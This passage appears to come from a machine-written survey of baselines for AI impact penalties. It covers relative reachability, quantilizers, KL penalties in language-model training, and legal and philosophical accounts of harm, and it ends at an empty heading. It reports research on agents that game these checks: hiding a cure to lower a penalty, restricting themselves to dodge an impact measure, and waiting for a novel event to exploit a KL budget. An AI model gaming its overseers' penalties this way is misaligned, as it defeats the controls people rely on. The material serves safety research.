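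These objections reflect a disagreement about how much a task reward can describe. Krakovna expects it to cover the effects that belong to the task. Lindner and colleagues reply that a task's consequences are often the reason for doing it, and that nobody can assign a reward to each one except in simple tasks. The cancer cure example supports their view. A designer can reward every state in which the cure exists, but the patients' recoveries still count as deviations and earn no reward, so the agent can still lower its penalty by keeping the cure secret. Rewarding the recoveries would fix this, but only if the designer anticipated them.

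Their own proposal uses a *causal graph*, a diagram with arrows from causes to their direct effects. If the task is to reach a goal state, its consequences are the effects that the goal's arrows point to. The baseline should stop the agent from undoing those effects and leave it free to undo anything else. In the Vase world, an arrow runs from the goal, "vase off the belt", to "vase intact", so the agent may not reverse the rescue. In the door example, the arrow to "vase broken" comes from "door open", not from the goal, "agent at the store", so the agent may close the door.

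This proposal separates the two examples correctly, but it requires a causal graph of the agent's surroundings, a task with a definite goal, and a rule for indirect effects. Lindner and colleagues leave tasks without a definite goal as an open problem. Indirect effects are difficult because protecting only direct effects would miss a recovery, which follows from the cure through several intermediate steps, while protecting everything that follows from the goal would also protect harmful results of finishing the task. Lindner and colleagues offer the idea as a direction for research and did not test it.

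### Future tasks

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues recommends the initial inaction baseline and derives a measure from a different idea, that side effects matter because somebody may later want the agent to do something else in the same surroundings. For example, an agent that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it afterwards.

The agent therefore earns an extra reward for remaining able to do other tasks. In the simplest version, each possible future task is to reach one particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the goal. A task is worth γⁿ if its goal is n steps away, or 0 if the goal is unreachable. The extra reward is proportional to the average value of these tasks.

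Without a baseline, this reward leads to interference. In a world with two states, sushi is first uneaten and then, by default, eaten, but the agent can block the change. If it lets the person eat, one of the two tasks remains possible, and the average is 0.5. If it keeps blocking, both remain possible, and with γ = 0.99 the average is (1 + 0.99)/2 = 0.995. Blocking is better unless the "eaten" task is at least 100 times as likely as the "uneaten" one.

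The remedy is to imagine a second agent that has done nothing since the start. Both agents then attempt the same future task, and the real agent gets the reward only when both have reached the goal. If the real agent needs n steps and the idle agent needs n′, the reward is γ raised to the larger of n and n′. In the sushi example, the idle agent can never reach the "uneaten" state, so that task gives no reward. Blocking the person now gives 0.99/2 = 0.495, slightly less than the 0.5 for leaving them alone.

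In a world without chance events, this provably removes interference. The larger of n and n′ is never smaller than n′, so no policy can earn more of the extra reward than doing nothing does. If the task itself gives no reward, the agent therefore has no reason to act.

In such a world, the method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability with the initial inaction baseline when only losses count. The agent therefore closes the door in the door example, but it can also have a reason to put a rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge this problem and rely on the task reward to prevent it.

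They tested the method in four kinds of grid world. Sushi and Box came from the earlier experiments. In this paper's Vase world, the vase stands still on the shortest path to the goal. Soko-coin is a version of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent collects two or three coins and may trap boxes to reach them faster. One group of agents computed the future-task reward exactly, using a sample of ten tasks, and another estimated it with a small neural network. For comparison, some agents had no extra reward, and others were rewarded for being able to return to the starting state. The table gives the average number of interferences (Sushi) or side effects (the other worlds) per episode.

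| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Return to start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no baseline, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, with baseline, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, no baseline, network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, with baseline, network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

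The baseline made a difference only in Sushi, the one world where something changes without the agent. The exact method with a baseline avoided every failure until it ran out of memory with three boxes. In that case, the network still caused about one side effect per episode, a third as many as an agent with no extra reward.

They chose β without using the hidden score from the earlier experiments. Of eight values, they took the highest at which the exact agents still earned the full task reward, or the network agents earned at least 90% of it. A designer could apply this rule outside a test environment.

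None of these worlds contains a delayed effect like the open door, or a rescue that the agent could reverse after being rewarded for it. The case for the initial inaction baseline in the door example therefore rests on penalties worked out by hand. These calculations show that the stepwise baseline can fail, but not how often such cases arise in practice. According to the NeurIPS 2020 meta-review, some reviewers were at first concerned that the paper relied on grid worlds with simple rewards and no randomness, but they later agreed to accept it.

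Chance is a problem for any baseline that predicts what would have happened. In an example from the appendix of Krakovna and colleagues' paper, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should leave the person alone in those cases and avoid breaking the vase itself in the other 90%. They conclude that the comparison should be with what would have happened on that particular occasion. A simulator can replay the same random events, but they don't know how to make this comparison outside a simulator.

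Lindner and colleagues suggest the opposite, which is to compare probabilities averaged over all outside disturbances. They are concerned with chaotic surroundings, where any movement eventually changes the weather, so every action looks like a large deviation. Averaging would remove much of that noise, but it can miss damage the agent causes in the vase example. If the agent kept the person out and then broke the vase itself 10% of the time, the probability of a broken vase would be unchanged, so the comparison would show no impact.

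### An agent that restricts itself

Relative reachability and attainable utility both depend on what the agent could do, which the agent may be able to change by restricting itself. In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, Armstrong (2020) calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would give up some reward now to limit its own later choices.

His example is a robot on a grid that earns a reward r the first time it stands on a blue button. The penalty is the change in how well it could achieve one auxiliary goal, reaching a red button. That value is γⁿ when the red button is n steps away. The robot starts seven steps from the red button. The short route to the blue button takes eight steps, passes within three steps of the red button and ends seven steps from it. The long route takes 46 steps and stays between seven and 30 steps from the red button.

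With the stepwise baseline, each step towards or away from the red button adds to the penalty. The penalty totals 2(γ³ − γ⁷) on the short route and 2(γ⁷ − γ³⁰) on the long one, or 0.60 and 0.42 if γ = 0.8. If r = 2 and β = 1, the discounted reward for the blue button is 0.34 by the short route and almost nothing by the long one. The penalty is larger than the reward on both routes, so the robot does best to stay where it is.

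Now suppose the robot can, without taking any time, stop itself from moving south for 14 turns, and that it can reach the red button only by a final move south. It then needs at least 15 turns to reach the button, so it receives a single penalty of γ⁷ − γ¹⁵, or 0.17. After that, it can take the short route without further penalty, because each step allows the same earliest arrival at the red button as a no-op would. Its total is 0.3355 − 0.1745 = 0.161, so restricting itself is better than standing still.

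The robot gives up the option of pressing the red button, which it never intended to press, solely because the penalty depends on what it could have done. Armstrong shows that the starting-state and initial inaction baselines have the same weakness. With those, the robot gains by making sure it can't reach the red button in fewer than seven turns.

In a follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), Armstrong concludes that the inconsistency arises because the penalty contains a search for the best policy open to the agent, not because the stepwise baseline resets at every turn. If the penalty depended only on states, it would be an ordinary reward function, and the agent would have no reason to restrict its future actions.

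He notes, however, that instead of removing "move south" from the robot's actions, a designer could describe the same restriction as a state of the world in which that action has no effect. The robot then formally counts as time-consistent, but it still steers itself into that state. Relative reachability, attainable utility and the future-task reward all involve a search for the best available policy, so changing the baseline alone does not remove the robot's incentive to do this.

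## What should the agent be compared with when doing nothing is dangerous?

Suppose an agent is driving a car along a winding road with an open cup of coffee in the holder. If it does nothing (a no-op), the car leaves the road and crashes. Krakovna and colleagues use this example to show a weakness of the stepwise inaction baseline, which replaces the agent's latest action with a no-op. The crash spills the coffee in the baseline, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling it by taking a bend too fast.

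A measure that counts gains as well as losses can be worse, because it can penalize the agent for avoiding a crash. Suppose a single no-op would wreck the car, and the measure compares only the next states. An intact car can reach many places that a wreck can't, so the agent gets a large penalty for every step it stays on the road and none if it crashes.

The initial inaction baseline handles the coffee correctly if the agent set off from a garage, because the comparison is then with a parked car. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver while the car is moving, and doing nothing from then on also ends in a crash. They conclude that designers need a safe baseline before they can use impact measures for any task that requires continuous control, and call finding one an open problem.

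### Chaotic surroundings

Even where inaction is safe, it can be a poor baseline, because small differences grow. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast on the day of a very close election. It serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits, the voter then chooses Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Compared with the world without that breakfast, the AI has changed the government. They think this should not count as a high impact, since any number of minor events could have swung an election that close.

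Lindner and colleagues explain why adjusting the scale β does not help. In chaotic surroundings, a high β stops the agent from moving at all. A β low enough to let it move may be too low to deter damage, because the measure penalizes damage and chaotic change alike. The problem is less serious if only unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, have chaotic effects, since the agent can do most of its work without those actions.

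Armstrong and Levinstein's answer is to compare probabilities instead of single courses of events. If V_w lists the coarse features of a possible world w, such as its air pressures, and X means that the AI was switched on, the impact is

R = max |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | not X)|, taken over all worlds w

Suppose a robot crosses a room, and the only feature is whether there is a storm three weeks later. A simulation in which the robot walks may contain a storm when one without the walk does not. But if the probability of a storm is 10% either way, R is 0. If the robot seeds clouds and raises the probability to 40%, R is 0.3.

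With many features, this formula can miss large changes, because V_w is a complete combination of values and each combination is very unlikely. Take 100 independent features that each have a 50% chance of being "high". If the AI raises each chance to 90%, the most likely combination has a probability of only 0.9¹⁰⁰, so R is about 0.00003. Comparing the features one at a time would give 0.4. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula as one of several options and suggest that softer versions of the maximum might also work.

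Lindner and colleagues raise two other objections. Coarse features can themselves be chaotic, as the weather is, and an advanced agent might change which features it uses in order to predict better. Prediction matters because the method uses the agent's own probabilities. If an AI can't foresee how apricots will affect a voter, it gives Alice the same chance with either breakfast. If it can, it gives her a chance near 1 with apricots and near 0 with biscuits, so the choice of breakfast counts as a large impact again. Armstrong and Levinstein see this as an advantage, since the method would separate accidental effects from deliberate ones. But it also means that as agents get better at prediction, the method does less to keep chaotic effects from counting as large impacts. Lindner and colleagues knew of no implementation in 2021.

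Probabilities don't help on the winding road either, because a car that nobody steers will almost certainly crash. In this case, the designer has to replace the no-op with another default.

### Other defaults

The obvious replacement for doing nothing is a safe policy that the designer writes by hand, such as "follow the road". The coffee stays in the cup in this baseline, so spilling it counts as a side effect. If the policy includes stopping at red lights, it also solves the red-light problem from the previous section, because the car brakes in the baseline and driving on counts as a deviation.

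The drawback is that somebody has to write the policy. Krakovna and colleagues say that "follow the road" is hard to define without reference to a particular task, and Lindner and colleagues add that writing safe policies takes expert time and isn't always feasible. Adding rules to the policy, such as braking for pedestrians, also means listing precautions, which impact measures were meant to make unnecessary. When a reader suggested judging whether the baseline itself was good or bad, Krakovna replied that a baseline should describe what happens by default, because saying what ought to happen usually requires human input for each environment.

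Alexander Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy and using it as the default at each step. A simple driving policy, for example, would keep the car on the road without anyone having to write down how, but its faults would become part of the baseline. If it spills coffee on sharp bends, the agent can spill coffee there too without penalty. The simple policy may also behave erratically in situations its training did not cover, which is where a safe default matters most.

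Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, proposed comparing what an agent does with what people expected it to do, in a discussion of what people mean when they say that something had an impact on them. He argued that a stepwise inaction baseline compares other drivers' behavior with a world where they all fall into a coma, so they have a huge impact on you simply by continuing to drive. If the baseline is what you expected, normal driving has almost no impact, and a driver who collapses at the wheel has a large one.

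Krakovna replied that the initial inaction baseline avoids the comas, because it compares each driver with one who never left the garage. Shah answered that the roads would then always be empty in the baseline, so a driver would constantly feel the impact of not being able to drive at 120 miles per hour. A person also has no equivalent of the start of an episode, so it is unclear when the period of inaction should start.

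Her other objection was that expectations are subjective, hard to elicit and perhaps not well defined. For example, someone may be surprised by a friend's behaviour and also feel that they should have expected it. Shah agreed that he had no clear way to code his baseline, and said he meant it as an account of human judgement, not as a penalty for agents. Expectations also adapt. If an agent spills the coffee every morning, its passengers will come to expect it, and the spill will stop counting. Negligence law partly avoids this problem by judging drivers against what a reasonable driver would have done (the comparison with law is not Shah's).

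### Quantilizers

A designer who can't describe safe behaviour may still have examples of it, such as records of how people do the job. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), used this idea in the *quantilizer*, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). She was concerned about systems that maximize an incomplete goal, such as making money on the stock market regardless of whether this causes a crash.

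A quantilizer starts from a trusted policy, which assigns a probability to each action. It ranks the actions by expected reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to those probabilities. If couriers have made 1,000 trips, the reward counts only speed, and q = 0.1, the quantilizer copies one of the 100 fastest trips at random.

Suppose the couriers ran a red light on 10 of the 1,000 trips, and all ten are among the fastest 100. The quantilizer will then run a red light on 10% of its trips, compared with 1% for the couriers. This tenfold increase is the worst case, because the quantilizer picks each of the fastest 100 trips with probability 1/100 instead of 1/1,000. The same argument applies to any harm measured on a scale that never goes below zero. Its expected value is at most 1/q times what it would be under the trusted policy, even if the designer has never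 thought of that harm.

This guarantee doesn't require a no-op or a prediction of what would have happened without the agent. It also covers chaotic effects. For example, if couriers almost never cause hurricanes, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 causes them at most ten times as often as couriers do.

However, the guarantee limits only harm. In *When to use quantilization*, Ryan Carey notes that the original theorems cover the case where anything missing from the reward can only be harmful. If some couriers stop to help people who have fallen, and the reward ignores this, the fastest 100 trips may include none where they stopped. The guarantee does not limit that loss. Carey also argues that the reward has to cover the mistakes people make often, since making them ten times as often may be intolerable. He thinks this is reasonable to ask because designers are unlikely to overlook mistakes they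 often make themselves.

Krakovna and colleagues instead object that a quantilizer helps prevent side effects but doesn't measure them. Among the 100 fastest trips, it doesn't favor the one that does the least damage.

The guarantee also weakens when an agent makes many choices. Suppose workers put up shelves with five bolts each, and skip each bolt independently 10% of the time. Every skipped bolt saves the same amount of time, the reward depends only on speed, and a shelf falls only if all five bolts are missing. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can choose separately at each bolt or choose among complete ways of putting up a shelf.

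| Who puts up the shelf | Average number of missing bolts | Chance that the shelf falls |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 0.5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Quantilizer choosing a whole shelf | 1.9 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Quantilizer choosing at each bolt | 5 | certain |

At each bolt, the fastest tenth of workers' actions are skips, so the quantilizer that chooses separately for each bolt skips all five. Each choice stays within its bound of 10, but the bounds multiply, so the limit for five choices is 10⁵ = 100,000. If the quantilizer samples whole shelves instead, the limit stays at 10.

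The column for missing bolts shows when separate choices are safe. If each missing bolt does a fixed amount of harm on its own, the total harm is ten times the harm the workers would do, the same limit as for one choice. The factor of 100,000 arises because the harm depends on the combination of missing bolts. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to problems with many steps and gives an efficient algorithm. Its framework generalizes repeated choices whose harms are independent, but the harms from the shelf's missing bolts are not independent.

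Sampling whole plans keeps the guarantee but limits how much the agent can improve on people. With q = 0.1, the agent does about as well as the best of ten human attempts. Choosing from the best tenth of actions at each of five steps is equivalent to picking one plan in 100,000, which makes the agent more capable but less safe.

For short tasks, a program can approximate a quantilizer by drawing ten samples from the trusted policy and keeping the one with the highest predicted reward. Long plans are harder to sample and score. One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls how to train a quantilizer an open problem.

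### Distance from a reference policy

Developers of language models already use a policy as a baseline. They first train a model to predict text, most of it written by people, and then use reinforcement learning to make its replies score well on a reward. The reward may come from people's ratings or from checking whether an answer is correct. To keep the model from drifting too far, they aim to maximize

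E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here y is a reply, π is the policy being trained and π_ref is the *reference policy*, usually the model before this stage of training. The *KL divergence* is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the replies that π produces. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and infinite if π ever gives a reply that π_ref never would. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

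Like an impact measure, this subtracts β times a deviation from the task reward. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) presents it as the standard objective for both kinds of reward, though many of the algorithms in use only approximate it. The policy that maximizes it is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

so training keeps the reference policy and tilts it towards reward, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) puts it. Suppose the reference policy gives a certain reply 1% of the time, and that reply earns 1 point while all others earn 0. With β = 1 its share rises to 2.7%, and with β = 0.2 it rises to 60%. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022), Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret the formula as an update of beliefs, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as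 the evidence.

The penalty depends on how unlikely an action is under the reference policy, not on its effects. If the reference policy is equally unlikely to delete a temporary file and a company's database, both deletions add the same amount to the penalty. The penalty therefore protects against harm only if the reference policy rarely takes harmful actions.

A KL limit is also looser than a quantilizer's. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats, and makes no action more than ten times as likely. If the reference policy causes an accident in one of every 100,000 runs, a policy that causes the accident in 20% of runs and otherwise behaves in the same way has a divergence of only 1.8 nats, although it makes the accident 20,000 times as likely. The KL divergence averages over everything the agent does, so ordinary behaviour in the other 80% of runs keeps the average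 low.

Other distances can be worse, such as *total variation*, which measures how much probability has moved from some actions to others. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that under a limit on total variation, only actions that maximize the reward become more likely. An agent could move 1% of its probability to a disastrous action that the trusted policy never takes and stay within a limit of a few percent. A finite KL limit prevents this, but it rules out only actions to which the trusted policy gives zero probability.

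### When the reference policy is a prediction

Cohen and colleagues mainly object that a language model's reference policy is a prediction of what people would do, not a trusted person, and a careful predictor rarely gives any action zero probability. If a person never takes some action but the predictor gives it a small probability, an agent that copies the predictor exactly has zero divergence from the predictor and infinite divergence from the person.

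They show that this matters most in new situations. Their idealized predictor considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those that a shorter program can express. One such hypothesis is that people act normally until some event E happens, and from then on do whatever maximizes the agent's reward. As long as E has never happened, this fits the data exactly as well as the hypothesis that people always act normally, and it gets less weight only because its program is longer.

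If the extra program takes 20 bits, the strange hypothesis has about a millionth of the weight of the normal one. An agent can then wait for E and switch to maximizing reward. Its total penalty for the switch is at most about 20 bits (14 nats), however long it goes on behaving that way. Extra training data helps only by using up simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that these run out extraordinarily slowly. They compare such events to new road conditions, which self-driving cars still meet after enormous amounts of data.

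They looked for the same pattern in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B. One copy, the agent, played a teacher, and an untrained copy played a student. The agent earned reward when a separate program rated the student's replies as positive in tone. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens (words or parts of words), and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply earned a neutral 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences. By then silence was the pattern of the conversation, so the reference model also predicted more of it. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time.

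A budget of 10 nats roughly allows behaviour that the reference policy would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would repeatedly say nothing to a student who has just said "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of the reference policy but further than that from the people it imitates.

Cohen and colleagues also made the conversations longer without changing the total budget, which lowered the average divergence per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. An agent can therefore change its behaviour completely while its divergence per token stays low, because most of the divergence occurs at the start and continuing the new behaviour adds little. They advise developers to monitor the total divergence.

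The experiment supports only part of the theory. The proof requires silence to be simple because it earns a good reward. Silence is simple and earns a good reward here, but the reward isn't why it is simple. The idealized predictor can't be built, and the agents were too weak to plan around a rare event. The budget was also stricter than the usual method, which subtracts a constant penalty per token. When the researchers tried that method, the agent either found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty or never learned anything. Armstrong and Levinstein expected this difficulty in tuning the scale of an impact measure.

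Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic predictor, which keeps every hypothesis that remains plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose a person will either overtake on a bend or stay in lane, and the probability of overtaking is 0.3, 0.2 and 0 under three hypotheses. The predictor gives overtaking a probability of 0 and staying in lane 0.7. The remaining 0.3 is the probability of asking a person for help. If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, an agent within a given KL budget of this predictor is also within that budget of the person.

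Nobody yet knows how to compute such a predictor efficiently, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it. In theory, requests for help become rare over time, but they would be most common in unfamiliar situations. A car that asks for help halfway round a bend still needs a safe default while it waits for an answer.

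## Which baselines do tort law and theories of harm use?

*Tort law* lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. Most road accidents fall under *negligence*, the part of tort law that deals with carelessness. Courts judging a driver also have to choose a baseline, which can be how things were before (temporal), how they would otherwise have been (counterfactual), or how they should have been (normative).

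The Scottish accident in the UK Supreme Court's *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015) involves all three. A 13-year-old girl got off a school minibus on a country road at dusk, stepped out from behind it and began to run. An oncoming driver hit her at about 50 mph, where the limit was 60 mph, and injured her severely. He could see the stationary bus, which had its hazard lights on, for at least 200 metres, and he did not slow down.

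### Damages

British courts use a counterfactual baseline. Under *Livingstone v Rawyards Coal Company* (1880), the victim should receive the sum that puts her where she would have been without the wrong. People often describe compensation as putting victims back where they were, which is accurate enough for a dented car. But the girl had no wages before the accident, so a comparison with the day before would give her nothing for a lost career. Her earlier position still matters as evidence, because a court cannot observe the life she would have led and has to estimate it from her health and abilities before the accident.

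That estimate has to include some later misfortunes and leave out others. In *Baker v Willoughby* (1970), a driver injured a pedestrian's leg, and a robber later shot the pedestrian in the same leg, which surgeons then amputated. The driver still had to pay for the disability he had caused, as if the shooting had never happened. In *Jobling v Associated Dairies* (1982), a worker with an injured back later developed an unrelated spinal disease, and his employer did not have to pay for the years after the disease disabled him.

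Wright (2003), in *Legal Responsibility*, describes a limit on liability that fits both results. A wrongdoer does not have to pay for harm that would have occurred anyway without wrongful conduct by anyone. The disease would have occurred without any wrongdoing, but the shooting would not have. The baseline is then a world in which everybody behaves lawfully, not the actual world with only the defendant's act removed.

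### The but-for test

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* is a summary of American law that courts can choose to adopt. *The "New" Duty and Causation Analysis* (Reynolds and Scales, 2010) quotes the *Restatement*'s main sections. Under section 26, conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without the conduct. Lawyers call this the *but-for test*.

To apply the test, a court must decide what replaces the conduct. If the driver had stayed at home, the girl would have crossed safely, but the same is true of a careful driver who had no chance of avoiding her. The Scottish trial judge imagined the driver still on the road and changed only his speed. The judge found that a reasonable speed was between 30 and 40 mph, and that the driver should have been doing no more than 40 for at least 100 metres before the bus. A car covers 100 metres in 4.47 seconds at 50 mph and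 in 5.59 seconds at 40 mph. The extra 1.12 seconds would have let the girl escape, so the excessive speed caused the injury. The driver was also careless in failing to notice her once she had stepped out, but at 50 mph he could not have reacted in time anyway.

The but-for test alone would make people liable for too much. Suppose the driver had raced through a village ten minutes earlier, then passed the bus at a careful 35 mph and still hit the girl. Without the earlier speeding, he would have arrived after she had crossed. Section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. Speeding through the village was wrongful because it endangered people there, so it does not make him liable for hitting the girl at the bus.

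Courts can disagree about how this limit applies to delayed effects. In an Iowa case that Reynolds and Scales describe, a thunderstorm blew a dismantled trampoline into a road, where it caused a car accident. The lower courts dismissed the claim because they thought nobody could have foreseen the accident. The Iowa Supreme Court adopted the Restatement's approach and revived the claim.

The girl's own carelessness also passes the but-for test, so the courts divided responsibility between her and the driver. The trial judge put her share at 90%, the first appeal court at 70%, and the UK Supreme Court at 50%. Lord Reed wrote that no such division can be shown to be correct, because there is no common measure for the driver's breach of a duty to somebody else and the girl's neglect of her own interests. Alexander Turner suggested that impact measures might need a rule for dividing a joint result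 among its contributors. Courts regularly make such divisions, but they have no formula that a program could use.

### The standard of care

Under Section 7 of the Restatement, people ordinarily have a duty to take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical harm. In the Scottish case, the reasonable speed was at least 20 mph below the speed limit, so obeying the traffic rules was not enough.

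The duty is mostly confined to risks that a person creates. Suppose one of the drivers who had stopped behind the bus saw the girl about to run out and could have stopped her by sounding the horn. His silence would pass the but-for test, but he would have had no legal duty to warn her. The legal scholar Stapleton (2009) gives a harsher example, in which a passer-by leaves a stranger's baby to drown in a puddle. Most courts would accept that the omission caused the death, yet courts throughout the common-law world agree that the passer-by had no duty to act.

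In the UK Supreme Court's *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024), the judges distinguish making matters worse from failing to confer a benefit. The facts show how much this distinction depends on the baseline. A driver, Kendall, crashed on black ice and began warning other motorists. He stopped after the police came, and the police later left with the ice still there. Another driver then lost control on the ice, and the collision killed Mr Tindall.

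The police left the ice as it was just before they arrived. But they made the road more dangerous than it would have been if they had never come, because Kendall would have continued his warnings. The widow's lawyers relied on the comparison with the police never coming, and lost. According to the case note *Unforeseeably Making Matters Worse*, Kendall had told the police call handler about the ice but not about his warnings. The court would not hold the police responsible for displacing a warning they had no reason to know about.

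One exception to the rule on omissions, in section 39 of the Restatement, covers people whose earlier conduct has created a continuing danger, even if they were not at fault. A driver whose car breaks down on a blind bend must take reasonable care to protect the traffic behind.

### Harm as a comparison

Philosophers disagree about which of these comparisons defines harm. On the historical view, an event harms people if it leaves them worse off than before. This view has the same difficulty as purely temporal damages, and it also implies that a doctor who slows a patient's decline without stopping it harms the patient. *What it means for an event to harm* develops a version that keeps a historical baseline but requires the event to cause the harmful state.

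The *counterfactual comparative account*, which the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg helped to develop, is more widely held. According to the formal statement in *Harm* (Hanna, 2015), an event is harmful overall for a person if that person would be better off in the closest possible world where it does not occur. "Closest" means most like the actual world.

Ben Bradley raised two difficulties for this account in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012). One is *pre-emption*, where one cause acts before another that would have had the same effect. Suppose a second speeding car had been right behind the first and would have given the girl the same injuries a moment later. She would have been no better off without the first collision, so the account implies that the first driver did not harm her.

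The other difficulty is that the account counts failing to benefit someone as harming them. In one example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. It would also imply that a driver who passes the girl safely on a wet day harms her by not offering a lift. Bradley concluded that the idea of harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it.

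Neil Feit defended the account against pre-emption cases in *Plural Harm* (2015), arguing that several events can together harm someone even if none does so alone. This argument fits the two-car case badly because the second car never touched the girl. In cases of failing to benefit, a defender can accept that Batman harmed Robin and add that not every harm is wrong, but this makes harm so common that avoiding it is hardly a useful rule.

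Hanna defends the account against both objections. De Villiers-Botha, in a paper also called *Harm*, argues that this defence fails and that both problems come from the same flaw in the account. Thieme, in *The question-centered account of harm and benefit*, thinks the mistake is to judge every act by the same criterion, and instead compares each act with the alternatives relevant in its situation. This would explain why giving away golf clubs is usually not a relevant alternative. However, someone still has to decide which alternatives are relevant.

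### A default level of well-being

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, turn this decision into an explicit part of the definition. They describe a situation by a *causal model*, a set of equations that say how each fact depends on others. Each outcome o has a utility u(o) between 0 and 1, and the model includes a *default utility* d, which works as a baseline. An action x harms a person if two conditions hold:

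- u(o) < d, so the person ends up below the default
- choosing x instead of some alternative x′ caused o instead of an outcome with higher utility

"Caused" here is broader than the but-for test, because we can hold some other facts as they actually were while changing the action. The second car never hit the girl. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the first collision, she is unhurt, so the first driver harmed her.

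Whether Batman harms Robin by keeping the golf clubs depends on the default utility d. If the default is Robin's utility without clubs, he is not below it and Batman has not harmed him. But if Batman is a professional golfer and Robin is his caddy, who has received new clubs every season, the default plausibly includes clubs, and keeping them from him is a harm. Similarly, leaving no tip harms a waiter in the United States but not in a country where waiters don't expect one. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for choosing d. They see this as an advantage, since people who disagree about harm can say exactly where they differ.

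The main example from Beckers and colleagues is a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take control, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures him. Suppose being unhurt is worth 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and hitting the vehicle 0, with d = 1. If we hold fixed that the car did not hit the vehicle, Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve harmed him. In reality, not swerving would have been worse for him. Beckers and colleagues call a harm *strict* only if the alternative would have turned out at least as well. This harm is not strict, so the manufacturer can say it was justified.

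Bob answers that the car could have alerted him and that he would have avoided both collisions. If the model includes alerting Bob as a third option and he is right about his driving, the harm is strict. The result therefore depends on both the default and the options the modeller includes.

### A default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a default action instead of a default utility. If an agent takes action a and the outcome is y, the harm is

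h = Σ P(y* | a, y) · max(U(y*) − U(y), 0), summed over the outcomes y* that the default action could have produced

This is the expected loss compared with the default action, given what actually happened. Gains are left out of h and counted separately as benefit.

They illustrate the definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. With no treatment as the default, the results are:

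| | Survive | Would have died untreated, but live | Would have lived untreated, but die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 30% | 0% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 40% | 10% |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, both treatments have an expected utility of 0.8, but the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2. An agent can take harm into account by maximizing U − λh, which has the same form as a task reward minus an impact penalty. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

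They call an action strictly harmful if another action offers at least as much expected utility with less expected harm. Their main result is that for any objective that depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome, as ordinary rewards do, some change in how actions lead to outcomes can make maximizing that objective select a strictly harmful action, even if the agent trains again in the changed environment. The proof assumes that the outcome matters enough to the user that the choice of action alone doesn't determine what they prefer. Maximizing U − λh never selects a strictly harmful action if λ is above 0.

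The table shows why ordinary objectives fail. Both treatments have the same survival rate, so records of who lived and died can't show which one kills people who would have recovered. A designer could add a fixed penalty for treatment 2, but this would penalize the wrong treatment if treatment 1 became the harmful one.

The theorem shows that such a change exists for every ordinary objective, but not how often one would occur in practice. Avoiding the problem with U − λh requires a causal model. No doctor can both treat a patient and leave the same patient untreated, so data on outcomes alone do not determine h. Richens and colleagues used a model fitted to trials of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole and found that a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit to symptoms by only 2%.

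### Where the two definitions disagree

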